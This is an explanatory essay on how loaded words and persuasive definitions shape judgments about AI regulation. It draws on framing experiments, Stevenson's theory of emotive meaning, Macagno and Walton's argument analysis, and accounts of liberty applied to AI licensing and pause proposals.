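# How emotive framing shapes public and expert judgment about AI regulation

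## What emotive framing is and how its effect can be measured

Emotive framing means describing something in words that convey approval or disapproval as well as information. It is common in political argument, including the debate over how governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters of a rule speak of "safety" and "safeguards", while opponents speak of "red tape", lost "freedom" or, in extreme cases, "totalitarian" control. Researchers have several ways to study whether such words change anyone's judgment of a policy or only signal a judgment the speaker already holds.

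A hypothetical rule might require the developer of a very large AI model to put it through a safety test and release it only if it passes. A supporter might call this "a common-sense safeguard that keeps untested AI away from our children". An opponent might call it "a bureaucratic chokehold that makes inventors beg for permission". Both are describing the same rule. Some of what they say can be true or false, such as the claims that a test must come before release or that developers need somebody's consent. The rest encourages the hearer to feel a certain way about the rule.

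Philosophers distinguish between a term's descriptive and emotive meaning. *Emotive meaning* (Phillips, 1998) says a term has descriptive meaning if it states facts, and emotive meaning if it expresses the speaker's attitudes or excites attitudes in others. A loaded word has strong emotive meaning, whatever its descriptive meaning. Macagno and Walton (2019) give "peace", "democracy" and "terrorism" as examples. On BBC radio in 1948, Bertrand Russell showed how words with different emotive meanings can all describe stubbornness: "I am firm, you are obstinate, he is a pig-headed fool."

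Emotive meaning is hard to determine from a dictionary. Stevenson observed in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937) that one must consider tone of voice, gesture and circumstances to know whether a speaker is informing people or trying to move them. "Safety test" may be a plain technical term in an engineering manual and a rallying cry in a campaign advertisement. Neutral wording is also a matter of degree, since even the plain statement of the invented rule contains "safety", and replacing "safety test" with "a test for dangerous behaviour" introduces "dangerous".

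The proposals to which people attach such words differ a good deal in what they would do:

- Testing and disclosure rules oblige developers to test their models, or to report what they know about the risks.
- Licensing requires a developer to get a government permit before building or releasing certain models.
- Liability rules settle who pays when an AI system causes harm.
- Pre-emption is a national law that stops states from making or enforcing their own rules.
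- A pause halts work on the most capable models for a time, in one country or under an international agreement.

Somebody who tells a pollster that they favour "AI regulation" may have any of these in mind, or none.

### Same facts, or different facts

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by how a matter is presented. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) distinguished two kinds that earlier writers had often treated as one.

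An equivalency frame is one of two or more wordings that state the same facts. If nine in ten models pass the invented test, an official can report that 90% pass or that 10% fail, and each figure implies the other. An emphasis frame stresses some considerations and leaves others out. One article about the rule might describe the faults that a test could catch, and another the months of delay for a new medical tool, so their readers learn different things.

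The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the most famous equivalency experiment in 1981. They described a disease that would kill 600 people and offered two programmes against it. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of the people who read this version, 72% chose the certain programme. Other people read about the same programmes in terms of deaths (400 would certainly die, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would), and 78% of them chose the gamble. Describing the same outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved reduced support for the certain programme from 72% to 22%.

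A shift like that seems hard to justify, because it violates invariance, the principle that a preference should not depend on arbitrary features of the description. A person who favours the invented rule on hearing that 90% of models pass, but opposes it on hearing that 10% fail, has two opinions about the same facts. A legislator who wants to follow public opinion cannot tell which one to follow.

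Some researchers dispute that framing effects are always errors. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, argued that a speaker's choice of wording can itself be evidence. An official who mentions a 10% failure rate rather than a 90% success rate may have expected fewer failures, and a listener can reasonably infer this. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman, in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, accept that the listener may be acting rationally but point out that invariance still fails, because the baselines suggested by the two wordings cannot both be right. Bermúdez (2022), in *Against extensionality*, defends only some framing effects as rational.

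Equivalency effects, though well known, are also easily weakened. When Druckman repeated the disease problem with students, support for the certain programme differed by 44 points between the two wordings. The gap shrank to 15 points when that programme carried the name of the student's own party and to 11 when it carried the opposing party's.

When an emphasis frame changes someone's answer, the change need not be a mistake. People may accept a Ku Klux Klan rally when a report presents it as a matter of free speech, and reject it when the report emphasizes public safety. On Druckman's analysis, they have not contradicted themselves, because the frame has brought in a different consideration and they may have decided that it matters more. The resulting opinion can still be bad. Someone who turns against the invented rule after reading that it would delay a cancer test by two years has responded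 reasonably to that claim, but will be wrong if the claim is false.

Loaded words mostly fall somewhere between the two types, so they are hard to study. "Forbid" and "not allow" are nearly equivalent, yet in the mid-1970s 44 to 48% of Americans would "not allow" a communist to give a speech, while only about 22% would "forbid" it. "Poor people" and "people on welfare" are not equivalent, as Druckman notes, because many poor people are not on welfare. "Safeguard" and "chokehold" are more like the welfare case, since a hearer could fairly take "chokehold" to mean long delays and frequent refusals. If that hearer then opposes the rule, we can't tell from the answer alone whether the cause was the disapproval in the word or the implied claim about delay.

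### Survey experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts or wordings, such as "safeguard" or "chokehold", and compare the groups' answers. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be similar in age, party and earlier opinions about AI. *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from EGAP, a network of political researchers, explains that the difference between the groups' answers then estimates the effect of the difference in text, plus some random noise.

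Random assignment cannot show which part of the text had the effect. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) gives the example of an imaginary country described to some respondents as "a democracy" and to others as "not a democracy". The label changes what people believe about the country's government, but also where they think the country is. Researchers can attribute the result to the feature under study only if each respondent would hold the same background beliefs whichever version they read.

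For the invented rule, B would include beliefs about who runs the test, how long it takes and how many models fail. Researchers can ask participants about these beliefs and check whether the groups differ. They can also state the details in both versions, although Dafoe and colleagues found that this evens out beliefs only about the stated details and whatever closely tracks them. Telling people to consider the scenario in the abstract did not help. Simple random assignment is enough for a campaigner who wants to know the total effect of a bill's name, including the inferences people draw from it, but showing that emotive meaning by itself moves opinion requires the stricter design.

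Researchers usually report results as a difference between averages on a 7-point scale, where 1 might stand for "strongly oppose" and 7 for "strongly support". In a January 2020 US survey, Sahn and colleagues gave about 1,800 people a fact about a public problem in positive or negative form, for example that 80% of Americans live close enough to a hospital for emergency care, or that 20% live too far away. Average anger was 3.06 with the positive wording and 3.73 with the negative. This difference of 0.67 can be reported as two-thirds of a step, 11% of the scale's six-step range, or 36% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual answers spread. The choice of measure affects how large the result sounds, and 36% sounds much larger than 11%.

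An average difference doesn't show how many people changed their answers or by how much. A difference of 0.67 would arise if two people in three shifted by one step, or if one in nine moved from one end of the scale to the other. With the reported standard error of 0.088, the plausible range for the effect runs from about 0.50 to 0.84. On a support scale, it also matters whether the average crosses the midpoint. A fall from 5.6 to 5.1 leaves the average respondent in favour, but an equal fall from 4.2 to 3.7 does not. Wording can also change one kind of answer without changing another. Sahn and colleagues found clear effects on anger and worry, but support for a remedy was almost identical whether they described it as increasing good outcomes or reducing bad ones.

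A finding of no effect also needs careful interpretation. Respondents may have met the loaded word so often before the survey that one more exposure adds nothing, a problem EGAP's guide calls pretreatment. The experiment may also be too weak to change anyone's opinion. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* by having a separate group read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, which shifted opinions within a single session.

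One concern about survey experiments is that respondents guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Mummolo and Peterson, in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, told some participants the purpose of the study, across five designs and more than 12,000 people, and the results did not change. It is less certain that survey results carry over to ordinary life. Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, compared experiments on Medicare and immigration with real government announcements on the same subjects. The experiments, in which everyone reads the text, changed attitudes. The announcements had a discernible effect only among people who had come across them.

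### Conjoint experiments

A conjoint experiment is a survey experiment in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) varied three features of proposed AI rules: whether the aim was "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI", whether governments or technology firms wrote the rule, and whether the rule was national or international. Respondents saw two proposals side by side, chose one, rated both from 1 to 7, and repeated this with further pairs.

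The usual summary is the average marginal component effect. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the change in the probability that people choose a proposal when one feature changes and the others stay fixed, averaged over all combinations of the other features. Suppose switching from national to international rules raises the chance of selection by 6 percentage points when governments write the rule and by 2 points when firms do. If both kinds of proposal are equally common, the average effect is 4 points, which doesn't match the effect for either kind.

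Lundgren and Tallberg report a 12-point gap between safety and innovation, which means respondents chose roughly 56% of the proposals aimed at safety and 44% of those aimed at innovation. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not determine the choice. Where the aims differed, respondents must have chosen the safety proposal about 60% of the time.

Conjoint experiments are good at ranking features but less good at separating the effect of a feature from the effect of its name. Lundgren and Tallberg took care to keep their labels parallel and neutral, and respondents first read a balanced summary of benefits and risks. But hardly anyone dislikes the word "safety", so unless the researchers also vary the label, some of the 12 points could come from the word itself.

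### Polls and text analysis

There are many polls on AI regulation, but a difference between two of them is hard to attribute to wording because separate polls usually also differ in date, sample, answer options and earlier questions. Earlier questions can have a very large effect. In a classic American case, 36% of respondents would let communist reporters work in the United States, compared with 73% among people who had just answered a question about letting American reporters work in a communist country. Comparing polls can suggest that a word matters, but to show it, the pollster has to assign the wordings at random within one survey.

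Text analysis counts or classifies the frames in speeches, news articles and laws. It can show who says "innovation" and who says "safety", and how the mix changes over the years. Druckman calls these frames in communication and distinguishes them from frames in thought, the considerations that a person treats as relevant. A newspaper may print "red tape" every day because its readers already dislike regulation, so even a close match between coverage and opinion doesn't show which influenced the other.

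### Who counts as the public, and who as an expert

The public means the adult residents of a country, whatever they know about AI. The quality of the samples used to study them varies. Sahn and colleagues used a panel that selects Americans by probability sampling. Lundgren and Tallberg filled quotas for age, gender and education from online panels in seven countries. Hou and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Random assignment makes the groups within any of these samples comparable, but it does not make the sample representative of the country.

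Experts are people who do AI research. A study can support conclusions about them only if it samples them separately, as *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) does when it reports results for AI researchers and the public side by side. Well-educated or well-informed respondents in a general survey still belong to the public, as do the "elite" respondents whom Lundgren and Tallberg identify by education, income and occupation. Legislators are a separate group because they decide on the proposals and most of them are not AI researchers.

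## How a definition can persuade

A speaker who wants people to approve of something can describe it with a word they already like. If the word doesn't fit, the speaker can redefine it. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson called this a persuasive definition in a 1938 essay, later reprinted in *Facts and Values* (1963). A persuasive definition gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning but leaves its emotive meaning much as it was, so people's approval or disapproval shifts to whatever the word now describes. The speaker may do this deliberately or without noticing.

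### Stevenson's account

Stevenson explained the process with an invented community in which "cultured" at first meant only widely read and acquainted with the arts. People admired those qualities and said the word in an admiring tone, until the word could stir admiration by itself. They then began to use it as a compliment for people who had only some of the qualities. Eventually the word had a strong emotive meaning but such a vague descriptive one that nobody was sure whether a cultured person had to know about the arts.

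One member of the community values reading and museums only when they develop imaginative sensitivity. He concedes that a certain person is well read, but insists that "the true meaning of 'culture,' is imaginative sensitivity". Nobody had used the word in exactly that sense before. If the others accept his definition, they will admire well-read people less and sensitive people more, although he has given them no argument for doing so.

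According to Stevenson, a persuasive definition works because the word's emotive meaning no longer depends on the description that first produced it. Vagueness also helps because it makes the new meaning seem natural, so hearers do not notice that someone is influencing them. If the new usage catches on, habit makes the change last. A more abrupt redefinition is easier to spot. When Spinoza used "God" for the single substance he thought everything was made of, he hoped to keep the reverence that the word aroused, but the orthodox saw that he had changed its meaning and called him an atheist.

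The words "true" and "real" are often a sign of a persuasive definition. People generally accept what they believe to be true, so "true" has come to suggest "to be accepted". A speaker who announces the "true meaning" of courage is therefore urging hearers to adopt a new meaning. Stevenson quoted a character in Aldous Huxley's novel *Eyeless in Gaza* who mocks the trick: "if you call imprisonment true freedom, people will be attracted to the prison."

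Some persuasive definitions are never stated. Nineteenth-century critics who said that Alexander Pope was "not a poet" were using "poet" in a very narrow sense. This was a matter of definition, but Stevenson thought it foolish to call it *merely* that, because the critics were taking an honoured title away from Pope.

Many definitions change attitudes without being persuasive in this sense. A scientist who coins a technical term draws attention to what it names, but would usually accept another word if people kept the distinction. This suggests a test: offer the speaker a different word for the same thing. The man who redefined "culture" could not accept a substitute, because he needs the admiration attached to that word. Stevenson also excluded cases in which the attitude changes first. "Fascist", for example, became an insult because people had come to disapprove of events in Germany in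 the 1930s, although speakers could then use the insult to persuade.

The reverse move keeps a word's descriptive meaning and changes its emotive meaning. The same man could instead have said that culture is only fool's gold and that imaginative sensitivity is the true metal. "Culture" would still have meant reading and the arts, but people would have thought less of it. In his 1944 book *Ethics and Language*, Stevenson called this a quasi-definition. In one of his examples, a speaker calls blackguards the most fascinating people. The speaker does not deny that they are base, but praises them because honest men are boring. A speaker can stipulate what a word refers to but not how people will feel about it, so a quasi-definition relies on tone of voice, gesture and metaphor.

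Stevenson invented the community in his example and measured nothing, so his account of persuasion is a hypothesis. He thought that persuasion seldom works unless hearers are already close to changing their minds, and that a definition may only give them the final push and then help the new attitude last.

### The argument inside a loaded word

Macagno and Walton (2008), in *The Argumentative Structure of Persuasive Definitions*, rejected Stevenson's explanation of why loaded words persuade, which treated emotive meaning as a word's tendency to produce a reaction. They objected that a word would then mean different things to hearers who reacted differently, and that a reaction does not explain how a word can support a conclusion.

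The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains how Stevenson answered the complaint about varying reactions. He compared a word's meaning to coffee's stimulating power, which stays much the same even though coffee affects tired and rested drinkers differently. The complaint about conclusions is harder to answer, because someone who feels a flicker of dislike on hearing "heretic" does not yet have a reason to think badly of the person it describes.

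On Macagno and Walton's account, the reason comes from an argument that the word compresses. Their example is the accusation "You are a heretic!" The speaker says only that the hearer belongs to a class of people, and leaves the hearer or the audience to supply the rest. Written out in full, with an invented fact to start it off, the argument looks like this:

| Part of the argument | Example | Question that attacks it |
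|---|---|---|
| Fact | You reject a doctrine of the church. | What evidence is there that you do? |
| Definition | Anyone who rejects a doctrine of the church is a heretic. | Is that the accepted meaning of "heretic", or a doubtful assumption about usage? |
| Classification premise | You are a heretic. | Do both the fact and the definition hold? |
| Value premise | Heretics are bad. | Does this audience think so, and does anything outweigh it? |
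| Conclusion | You are bad. | Do both premises use "heretic" in the same sense? |

The table combines two standard patterns of reasoning. In an "argument from verbal classification", the fact and the definition support the claim that the word applies to the thing. (Macagno and Walton call the general rule, labeled "definition" in the table, the "classification premise".) In an "argument from values", the good or bad quality then becomes a reason for or against something.

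The questions about facts and definitions are adapted from Macagno and Walton's. They list none for the argument from values, but its wording suggests two. Its premise is that a value is positive or negative "as judged by" a particular person, so one can ask whether this hearer judges it that way. One can also ask whether another value matters more. Macagno and Walton discuss Hal, a diabetic who will die without insulin and can get it in time only by taking some from Carla's house without her permission. A person may disapprove of taking other people's property and still think that Hal should take the insulin.

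This analysis separates Stevenson's two moves. A persuasive definition changes the definition of a term but keeps the value premise. In a dialogue from his 1944 book, two people who both admire culture disagree about a friend with little formal education. One says the friend lacks culture, and the other replies that culture "in the true and full sense" means imaginative sensitivity and originality, which the friend has. A quasi-definition changes the value premise instead. For example, it can change the premise that blackguards are bad while everyone still agrees on who the blackguards are.

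A dispute that seems to be about values may therefore be about classification. Macagno and Walton (2008), in *Persuasive Definitions*, describe two people debating whether the law should allow euthanasia. One supports it, and by "euthanasia" means taking a dying patient off life support at the patient's request. The other calls it murder, and means giving the patient a lethal drug. Once they notice this, they may find they disagree about less than they thought. Clarifying terms won't always help, though. In the abortion debate, asking what each side means by "life" tends to uncover another disagreement, because much of the argument is about the embryo's status.

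A redefinition can also remove the disapproval from a word. In another of their cases, John tells Mary that it was selfish of her to cut into the lunch queue. Mary proposes to define "selfish" as acting on one's own desires. She says everybody always does that, so everybody is always selfish and John cannot fairly condemn her for it. Her definition makes the classification premise true of every action, but it removes the grounds for the value premise. People disapprove of selfishness because it means disregarding others, and her definition omits that. John can accept the definition and still say that pushing in was unfair to the people she passed.

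Macagno and Walton show what a hearer would have to accept for a loaded word to be a good reason, but not that hearers actually reason this way. Some may simply react, as Stevenson supposed. If people respond to a word because of what they infer from it, giving everyone the same full description of a policy should remove most of the word's effect, whereas much of the effect should remain if the word works by association. Only an experiment that controls what people believe about the policy could distinguish between these explanations.

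### Is a persuasive definition always deceptive?

Many logicians have condemned persuasive definition. In *Definition* (1950), Richard Robinson called it "at best a mistake and at worst a lie", because it changes how people value things while they think they are learning facts. Patrick Hurley's logic textbook describes it as masquerading as an honest assignment of meaning. Pruś and Aberdein (2022), in *Is Every Definition Persuasive?*, quote both as examples of a hostility that Stevenson did not share. He thought it essential to distinguish persuasion from proof, but said pointing out persuasion was not the same as condemning it.

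*Rape and Persuasive Definition* (Burgess-Jackson, 1995) examined competing definitions of rape, each of which depends on a theory about marriage and the position of women. According to Macagno and Walton's summary, Burgess-Jackson held that redefining a vague word is legitimate when the new definition supplies a criterion for deciding cases that ordinary usage neither clearly includes nor clearly excludes. This implies that a redefinition is not legitimate if it changes whether the word applies to a clear case.

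The history of rape law is a problem for the vagueness test, which permits redefining a word only where its meaning is vague. *Raising the Tone* (Aberdein, 2006) recounts that the law once treated rape as an injury by one man to another man's property. Later the definition became sex without consent, but an exemption for husbands survived in Britain and most American states as recently as the 1980s. The law excluded husbands explicitly, so abolishing the exemption changed how it classified a clear case, and few people now think this was a trick with words. A defender of the test could reply that "rape" was vague in ordinary speech even where the statute was exact, but then almost any politically important word would be vague enough to redefine.

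Aberdein's own criticism concerns a further proposal, by radical feminists, to extend "rape" to much sex that the consent standard permits. Opponents said this would trivialise the word. Burgess-Jackson replied that they were assuming what they had to prove, that the added cases are less serious. Aberdein thinks Burgess-Jackson is also making an assumption, that the public will adopt the whole theory along with the new definition. If people accept only the definition, they will go on judging the added cases as they did before, and the redefinition will backfire because the word will lose some of its force.

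To explain such failures, Aberdein replaces emotive meaning with the broader notion of tone, as he had already done in the essay that Russell (1998) discusses in *Comments on Aberdein's Essay on Persuasive Definition*. Tone is the part of a word's meaning that does not affect whether a sentence is true. "He is a patriot and supports the government" and "He is a patriot but supports the government" are true in the same circumstances but differ in tone. A persuasive definer changes what a word means or refers to and presents its tone as unchanged, but may be unable to keep the tone from changing. Aberdein compares the careless definer, who does not care whether the tone will survive, to the bullshitter in Harry Frankfurt's analysis, who does not care whether a statement is true. The fault in both cases is closer to negligence than to lying.

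Carelessness about what a term refers to can also do damage. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon and the writer Andrea Dworkin drafted a model law that defined pornography as the sexually explicit subordination of women in pictures or words. They meant it to cover what people already called pornography. After a similar definition entered Canadian law, the authorities raided gay bookshops, while mainstream pornography was little affected. Aberdein argues that the definition relied on a contested theory about pornography's effects, so people who did not share the theory applied the words to different things.

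His alternative to the vagueness test follows from these cases. A definition that rests on a theory is a disguised argument, and an honest definer makes that argument explicit to everyone involved. Nobody can fairly accuse definers of deception if they have stated their reasons openly, but they still have to win the argument if they want their definition to prevail. The change from property to consent passed this test because its supporters had a coherent theory and persuaded people of it. Most political slogans would fail, since a slogan has no room for an argument. A slogan that fails may still be true, but the speaker has yet to give a reason for it.

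Walton defended persuasive definitions on similar grounds. Pruś and Aberdein quote his 2001 view that there is nothing inherently fallacious about persuasion, and that one should treat a persuasive definition as an argument. Whoever offers it has the burden of proof, and hearers may question it, propose their own definition, or argue for keeping the existing usage. Walton had studied cases with real consequences, such as Ronald Reagan's use of "truly needy" to cut social benefits and a redefinition of "wetlands" under George H. W. Bush that let investors develop land the old definition had covered. He warned that deception becomes possible as soon as a new meaning departs from the one the audience is used to.

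The same standard also applies to loaded words in general. Macagno and Walton (2010) argue in *The Argumentative Uses of Emotive Language* that such words are often reasonable when the issue is about values, but become fallacious when they block critical questions or hide the need for them. If a speaker calls Bob "a bloody criminal" before anyone has established what Bob did, the strong language can distract listeners from the missing evidence. After a fair conviction, the same words would be rude but would not hide a lack of evidence.

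If every definition serves somebody's purpose, it is unclear how persuasive definitions differ from any others, a problem Walton described as unsolved. Some theorists accept that nearly all definitions are persuasive. Pruś and Aberdein reply that this would make the category useless. They propose that a definition is persuasive when somebody puts it forward to support a claim in a discussion and an alternative definition exists. This depends on how people use the definition and can't be determined from its wording. The astronomers' 2006 definition of "planet", which excluded Pluto, qualifies, while a dictionary's definition of a full English breakfast hardly ever will.

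This solves the problem of classification at a price. "Planet" has little emotive meaning, so Pruś and Aberdein's category is much wider than Stevenson's, and calling a definition persuasive no longer implies that it trades on approval or disapproval. They also leave open how to judge the definitions that fall into the category. They offer four starting rules:

- Treat a definition used in a discussion as an argument.
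- Place the burden of proof on the definer.
- Require a sufficient reason for replacing the existing meaning.
- Consider whether the setting allows persuasion at all, since a campaign speech has different standards from a contract.

But these rules do not specify what counts as a sufficient reason, and they barely cover definitions that a speaker never states. Pruś and Aberdein list disguised definitions as a topic for further work.

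*Persuasive Definition*, an entry by the French language-research laboratory ICAR, returns to Stevenson's dialogue about the uneducated friend. It points out that the speaker who says the friend lacks culture is also relying on a definition, the traditional one, and trying to influence the other speaker, yet Stevenson labelled only the new definition persuasive. Placing the burden of proof on whoever proposes a new definition is sensible where people need a word to stay stable, as in a contract. In a political argument, however, it favours whoever's definition became customary first, even if it became customary through persuasion.

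### When a dispute about a word is a real dispute

Stevenson showed why it can be premature to dismiss an argument as "just semantics", as people often do when they discover that the two sides mean different things. He imagined two men arguing about whether a law is just. One calls a law just if it has consequences A and B, and the other if it has B and C. They investigate and agree that the law leads to A and B but not to C. The law is therefore just in the first man's sense and unjust in the second's, as each man claimed. They have no factual disagreement left, but the first still supports the law and the second still opposes it.

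Stevenson called this a disagreement in attitude rather than belief. More facts may still help, because the second man might learn that C has consequences he dislikes and lose interest in requiring it. Stevenson thought that if no such discovery changed either man's mind, only exhortation could end the dispute.

In 2013 the philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell gave a different account of cases like this, which they called "metalinguistic negotiation". Two speakers can use a word in different senses, and each can say something true in that sense, while they disagree about what the word ought to mean. One of their examples is whether waterboarding, an interrogation method that simulates drowning, is torture. One speaker might use the broad definition in the United Nations convention against torture, and the other a much narrower one adopted by American government lawyers. Explaining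 the two definitions would not end the argument. Laws forbid torture and most people condemn it, so choosing a definition also helps decide what interrogators may do.

For Stevenson, the two men arguing about the law disagree because their attitudes differ. Plunkett and Sundell's account gives reasons a larger role, because people can argue about which definition better serves the purpose they need the word for. A ban on torture, for example, exists to protect prisoners from certain kinds of treatment, and a definition that lets interrogators inflict the same suffering by a new method serves that purpose badly.

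Some disputes about words are still misunderstandings. One can test for this by giving each meaning its own word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. The two people debating euthanasia might largely agree once they replaced that word with "stopping treatment" and "giving a lethal drug", but the two people debating waterboarding would still disagree about whether to allow it.

### A four-step test

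Macagno and Walton's analysis leads to a simple procedure for examining a claim that contains a loaded word:

1. Replace the word with a neutral description of the thing under discussion.
2. State the classification premise, along with the definition that it needs.
3. State the value premise.
4. Ask whether both premises hold for the same sense of the word.

The test replaces the word only for long enough to see what the speaker is claiming, and the speaker may turn out to be entitled to use it. The psychologist Robert Thouless hoped that political thinking would one day do without words such as "freedom" and "totalitarian" altogether, an idea that Aberdein calls Orwellian. The test also does not measure how persuasive a word is, since a slogan that fails every step can still win votes.

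The procedure works for older controversies as well as for claims about AI treaties. One example is the libertarian slogan "Taxation is theft", which Macagno and Walton use to illustrate redefinition. A fairly neutral description is that the state requires people to pay it part of their income, penalises those who refuse, and spends the money on public purposes. The classification premise is that this is theft, and defining theft as "taking people's property without their consent" would support it. The value premise is that theft is wrong.

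The classification premise is plausible in that broad sense of "theft", at least for a taxpayer who objects to paying. The value premise is much weaker. Most people accept that a court may seize a debtor's car, and many would forgive Hal for taking the insulin, so they do not think taking property without consent is always wrong. Theft in the ordinary legal sense requires taking property unlawfully. People condemn theft in this sense much more readily, but a tax imposed by law does not meet that definition. The slogan seems convincing if a hearer accepts the classification in the broad sense and then condemns taxation in the legal one.

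A libertarian can answer that theft can be legal, as when a government confiscates the property of a persecuted minority. "Theft" would then mean taking what a person has a moral right to keep. Both premises might be true in this sense, but the classification premise now depends on the substantial claim that people have a moral right to all of their income before tax. Opponents will say that property rights depend partly on laws, courts and public services, which taxes pay for. The libertarian may have a good reply, but it will require an argument for a theory of property, which calling taxation "theft" does not provide.

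## "Freedom" and "totalitarian" in arguments about AI regulation

Opponents of AI rules often describe them as attacks on freedom, and a few call the strictest proposals totalitarian. Supporters also appeal to freedom, for example when they complain that a handful of companies are making decisions for everybody else. Hardly anyone in these debates opposes freedom or favours totalitarianism, so the premise that freedom is good or totalitarianism bad is seldom the weak point. It is more often doubtful whether the word fits what it is being used to describe, and the word may also change meaning partway through the argument.

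### Three accounts of freedom

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin distinguished negative from positive liberty in a 1958 essay. Negative liberty is the absence of interference by other people, and positive liberty is control over one's own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) illustrates the difference with a smoker driving through town. She has negative liberty because nobody blocks the road or tells her where to turn. But she lacks positive liberty because she is driving to the tobacconist to satisfy an addiction she wishes she didn't have, and she will probably miss a train to an appointment that matters to her.

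Berlin thought positive liberty was open to abuse. Someone who claims to know what another person's "real" self wants can force that person to obey and call it liberation, as Soviet leaders did. Later defenders of positive liberty, such as John Christman, avoid this problem by looking only at how people come to have their desires. In Christman's view, a victim of indoctrination is unfree, but forcing people to live in a particular way never makes them freer.

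MacCallum (1967), in *Negative and Positive Freedom*, denied that negative and positive freedom are separate concepts. On this account, every claim about a person's freedom has the form "x is free from y to do or become z", where x is an agent, y is an obstacle and z is an action or condition. People who seem to hold rival concepts of freedom fill in x, y and z differently. MacCallum described historical quarrels over the nature of freedom as attempts by opposing parties "to capture for their own side the favorable attitudes" that go with the word. This is close to Stevenson's idea of persuasive definition, although MacCallum thought that genuine confusion had also played a part.

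The formula is most useful when a phrase leaves out one of its parts. MacCallum expands "freedom from hunger", a phrase from Franklin Roosevelt's era, to mean that people should be free from the economic and political conditions that prevent them from getting enough food. The phrase does not simply mean not being hungry, since Roosevelt was not trying to stop dieters and hunger strikers from choosing to go hungry. "Freedom from dangerous AI" needs the same expansion, because it does not specify what the danger stops people from doing.

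Philip Pettit developed a third account, freedom as non-domination, in which people are free to the extent that nobody can interfere arbitrarily in their affairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* introduces it with a slave whose master happens to leave him alone. It seems absurd to call the slave free, because the master could start whipping him at any time. Skinner's *A Third Concept of Liberty* examines this tradition in response to the widespread belief that MacCallum's formula covers every case. The formula covers the slave only if the master's unused power counts as an obstacle.

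Much then depends on the meaning of "arbitrary". Some republicans hold that power is not arbitrary if effective rules control it and everyone concerned knows them. Others require the people subject to the power to control it themselves. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice. When Bob refuses her pleas that evening, he interferes with her without dominating her.

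People want more from freedom than non-domination. Most would not want to live in a community that regulated their lives down to the smallest detail, even if the rules were well known and properly controlled. A critic of regulation can therefore accept Pettit's account and still object to the number of rules.

### Whose freedom a licence restricts

Suppose a law requires a government licence to train an AI model above a certain size. MacCallum's formula gives a different result for each person affected.

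| Agent | Free from | To do | Effect of the licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | Having to ask permission | Train and release its biggest models when it likes | A loss, though it can afford lawyers and delays |
| Small developer | Costs and delays it cannot afford | Compete with the large laboratories | A severe loss if the law covers its models, and none if they fall below the size limit |
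| Citizen who uses AI | Limits on which models are available | Work or study with the newest tools | A loss if licensing delays or blocks useful models |
| Citizen whom other people's AI might harm | Fraud, cyberattacks and accidents | Use a bank or hospital safely | A gain if licensing prevents the harm, and none if it doesn't |

All four rows can be true at once. "Licensing takes away our freedom" accurately describes the laboratory's position, but the word "our" extends the claim to everyone. "Licensing protects our freedom" likewise presents one party's gain as everyone's. Judging between the two claims requires knowing how often the agency refuses licences and how much harm it prevents, and deciding how to weigh one party's loss against another's gain.

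Defenders of licensing can appeal to negative liberty rather than positive liberty. A criminal who uses an AI model to empty someone's bank account is interfering with that person, so preventing the theft protects the victim's negative liberty. Berlin's warning would apply if defenders argued instead that adults are "truly" freer when an official stops them from using a chatbot they want to use.

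Pettit's account focuses on how the agency makes its decisions. An agency that could refuse any application without giving reasons would dominate developers even if it had never refused one. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Federal Reserve, whose discretionary power need not reduce anyone's freedom as long as it is answerable to publicly understood goals and limits. An AI regulator that published its tests, gave written reasons and allowed appeals could meet the same standard.

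One American arrangement is harder to judge. According to the Internet Governance Project, a research group sceptical of a pause, an executive order of June 2026 directed federal agencies to develop a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered". Developers of those models could then give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary, so on paper it interferes with nobody. But developers cannot know in advance how officials will apply a secret threshold. If the scheme became compulsory, that secrecy would violate the republican requirement that rules be commonly known.

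Private companies can dominate people too. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months and objected to leaving decisions about the future of civilisation to "unelected tech leaders". The classification premise, that these leaders are unelected, is obviously true. The value premise, that unelected people should not make such decisions, is less secure, because nobody elects the heads of car companies either, and few people mind as long as the law controls what they may sell. The complaint is strong if AI companies can impose serious risks on the public without that kind of legal control. That would be a reason for some form of public control, but not specifically for a pause.

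Supporters of a pause also use milder words that suggest freedom. The Internet Governance Project quotes a June 2026 post in which the AI company Anthropic wrote that "it would be good for the world to have the option to slow" AI development. An option sounds like a gain in freedom that takes none from anyone else. In MacCallum's terms, the agent is "the world", the obstacle is competition between companies and states, and the action is slowing down. The world can exercise this option only if someone stops the companies that would rather continue. The quoted sentence doesn't mention that these companies would lose some freedom, though that loss may be worthwhile.

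### Montana's Right to Compute Act

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) writes a freedom of this kind into law. It declares that the property and free-expression clauses of the state constitution "embody the notion of a fundamental right" to own and use computational resources. The state and its cities and counties may restrict lawful uses only when the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to serve a compelling government interest. This standard would not apply to federal rules, but a state licensing or testing rule for AI models would probably have to meet it, because the Act's list of restrictions includes any "test" or "permit".

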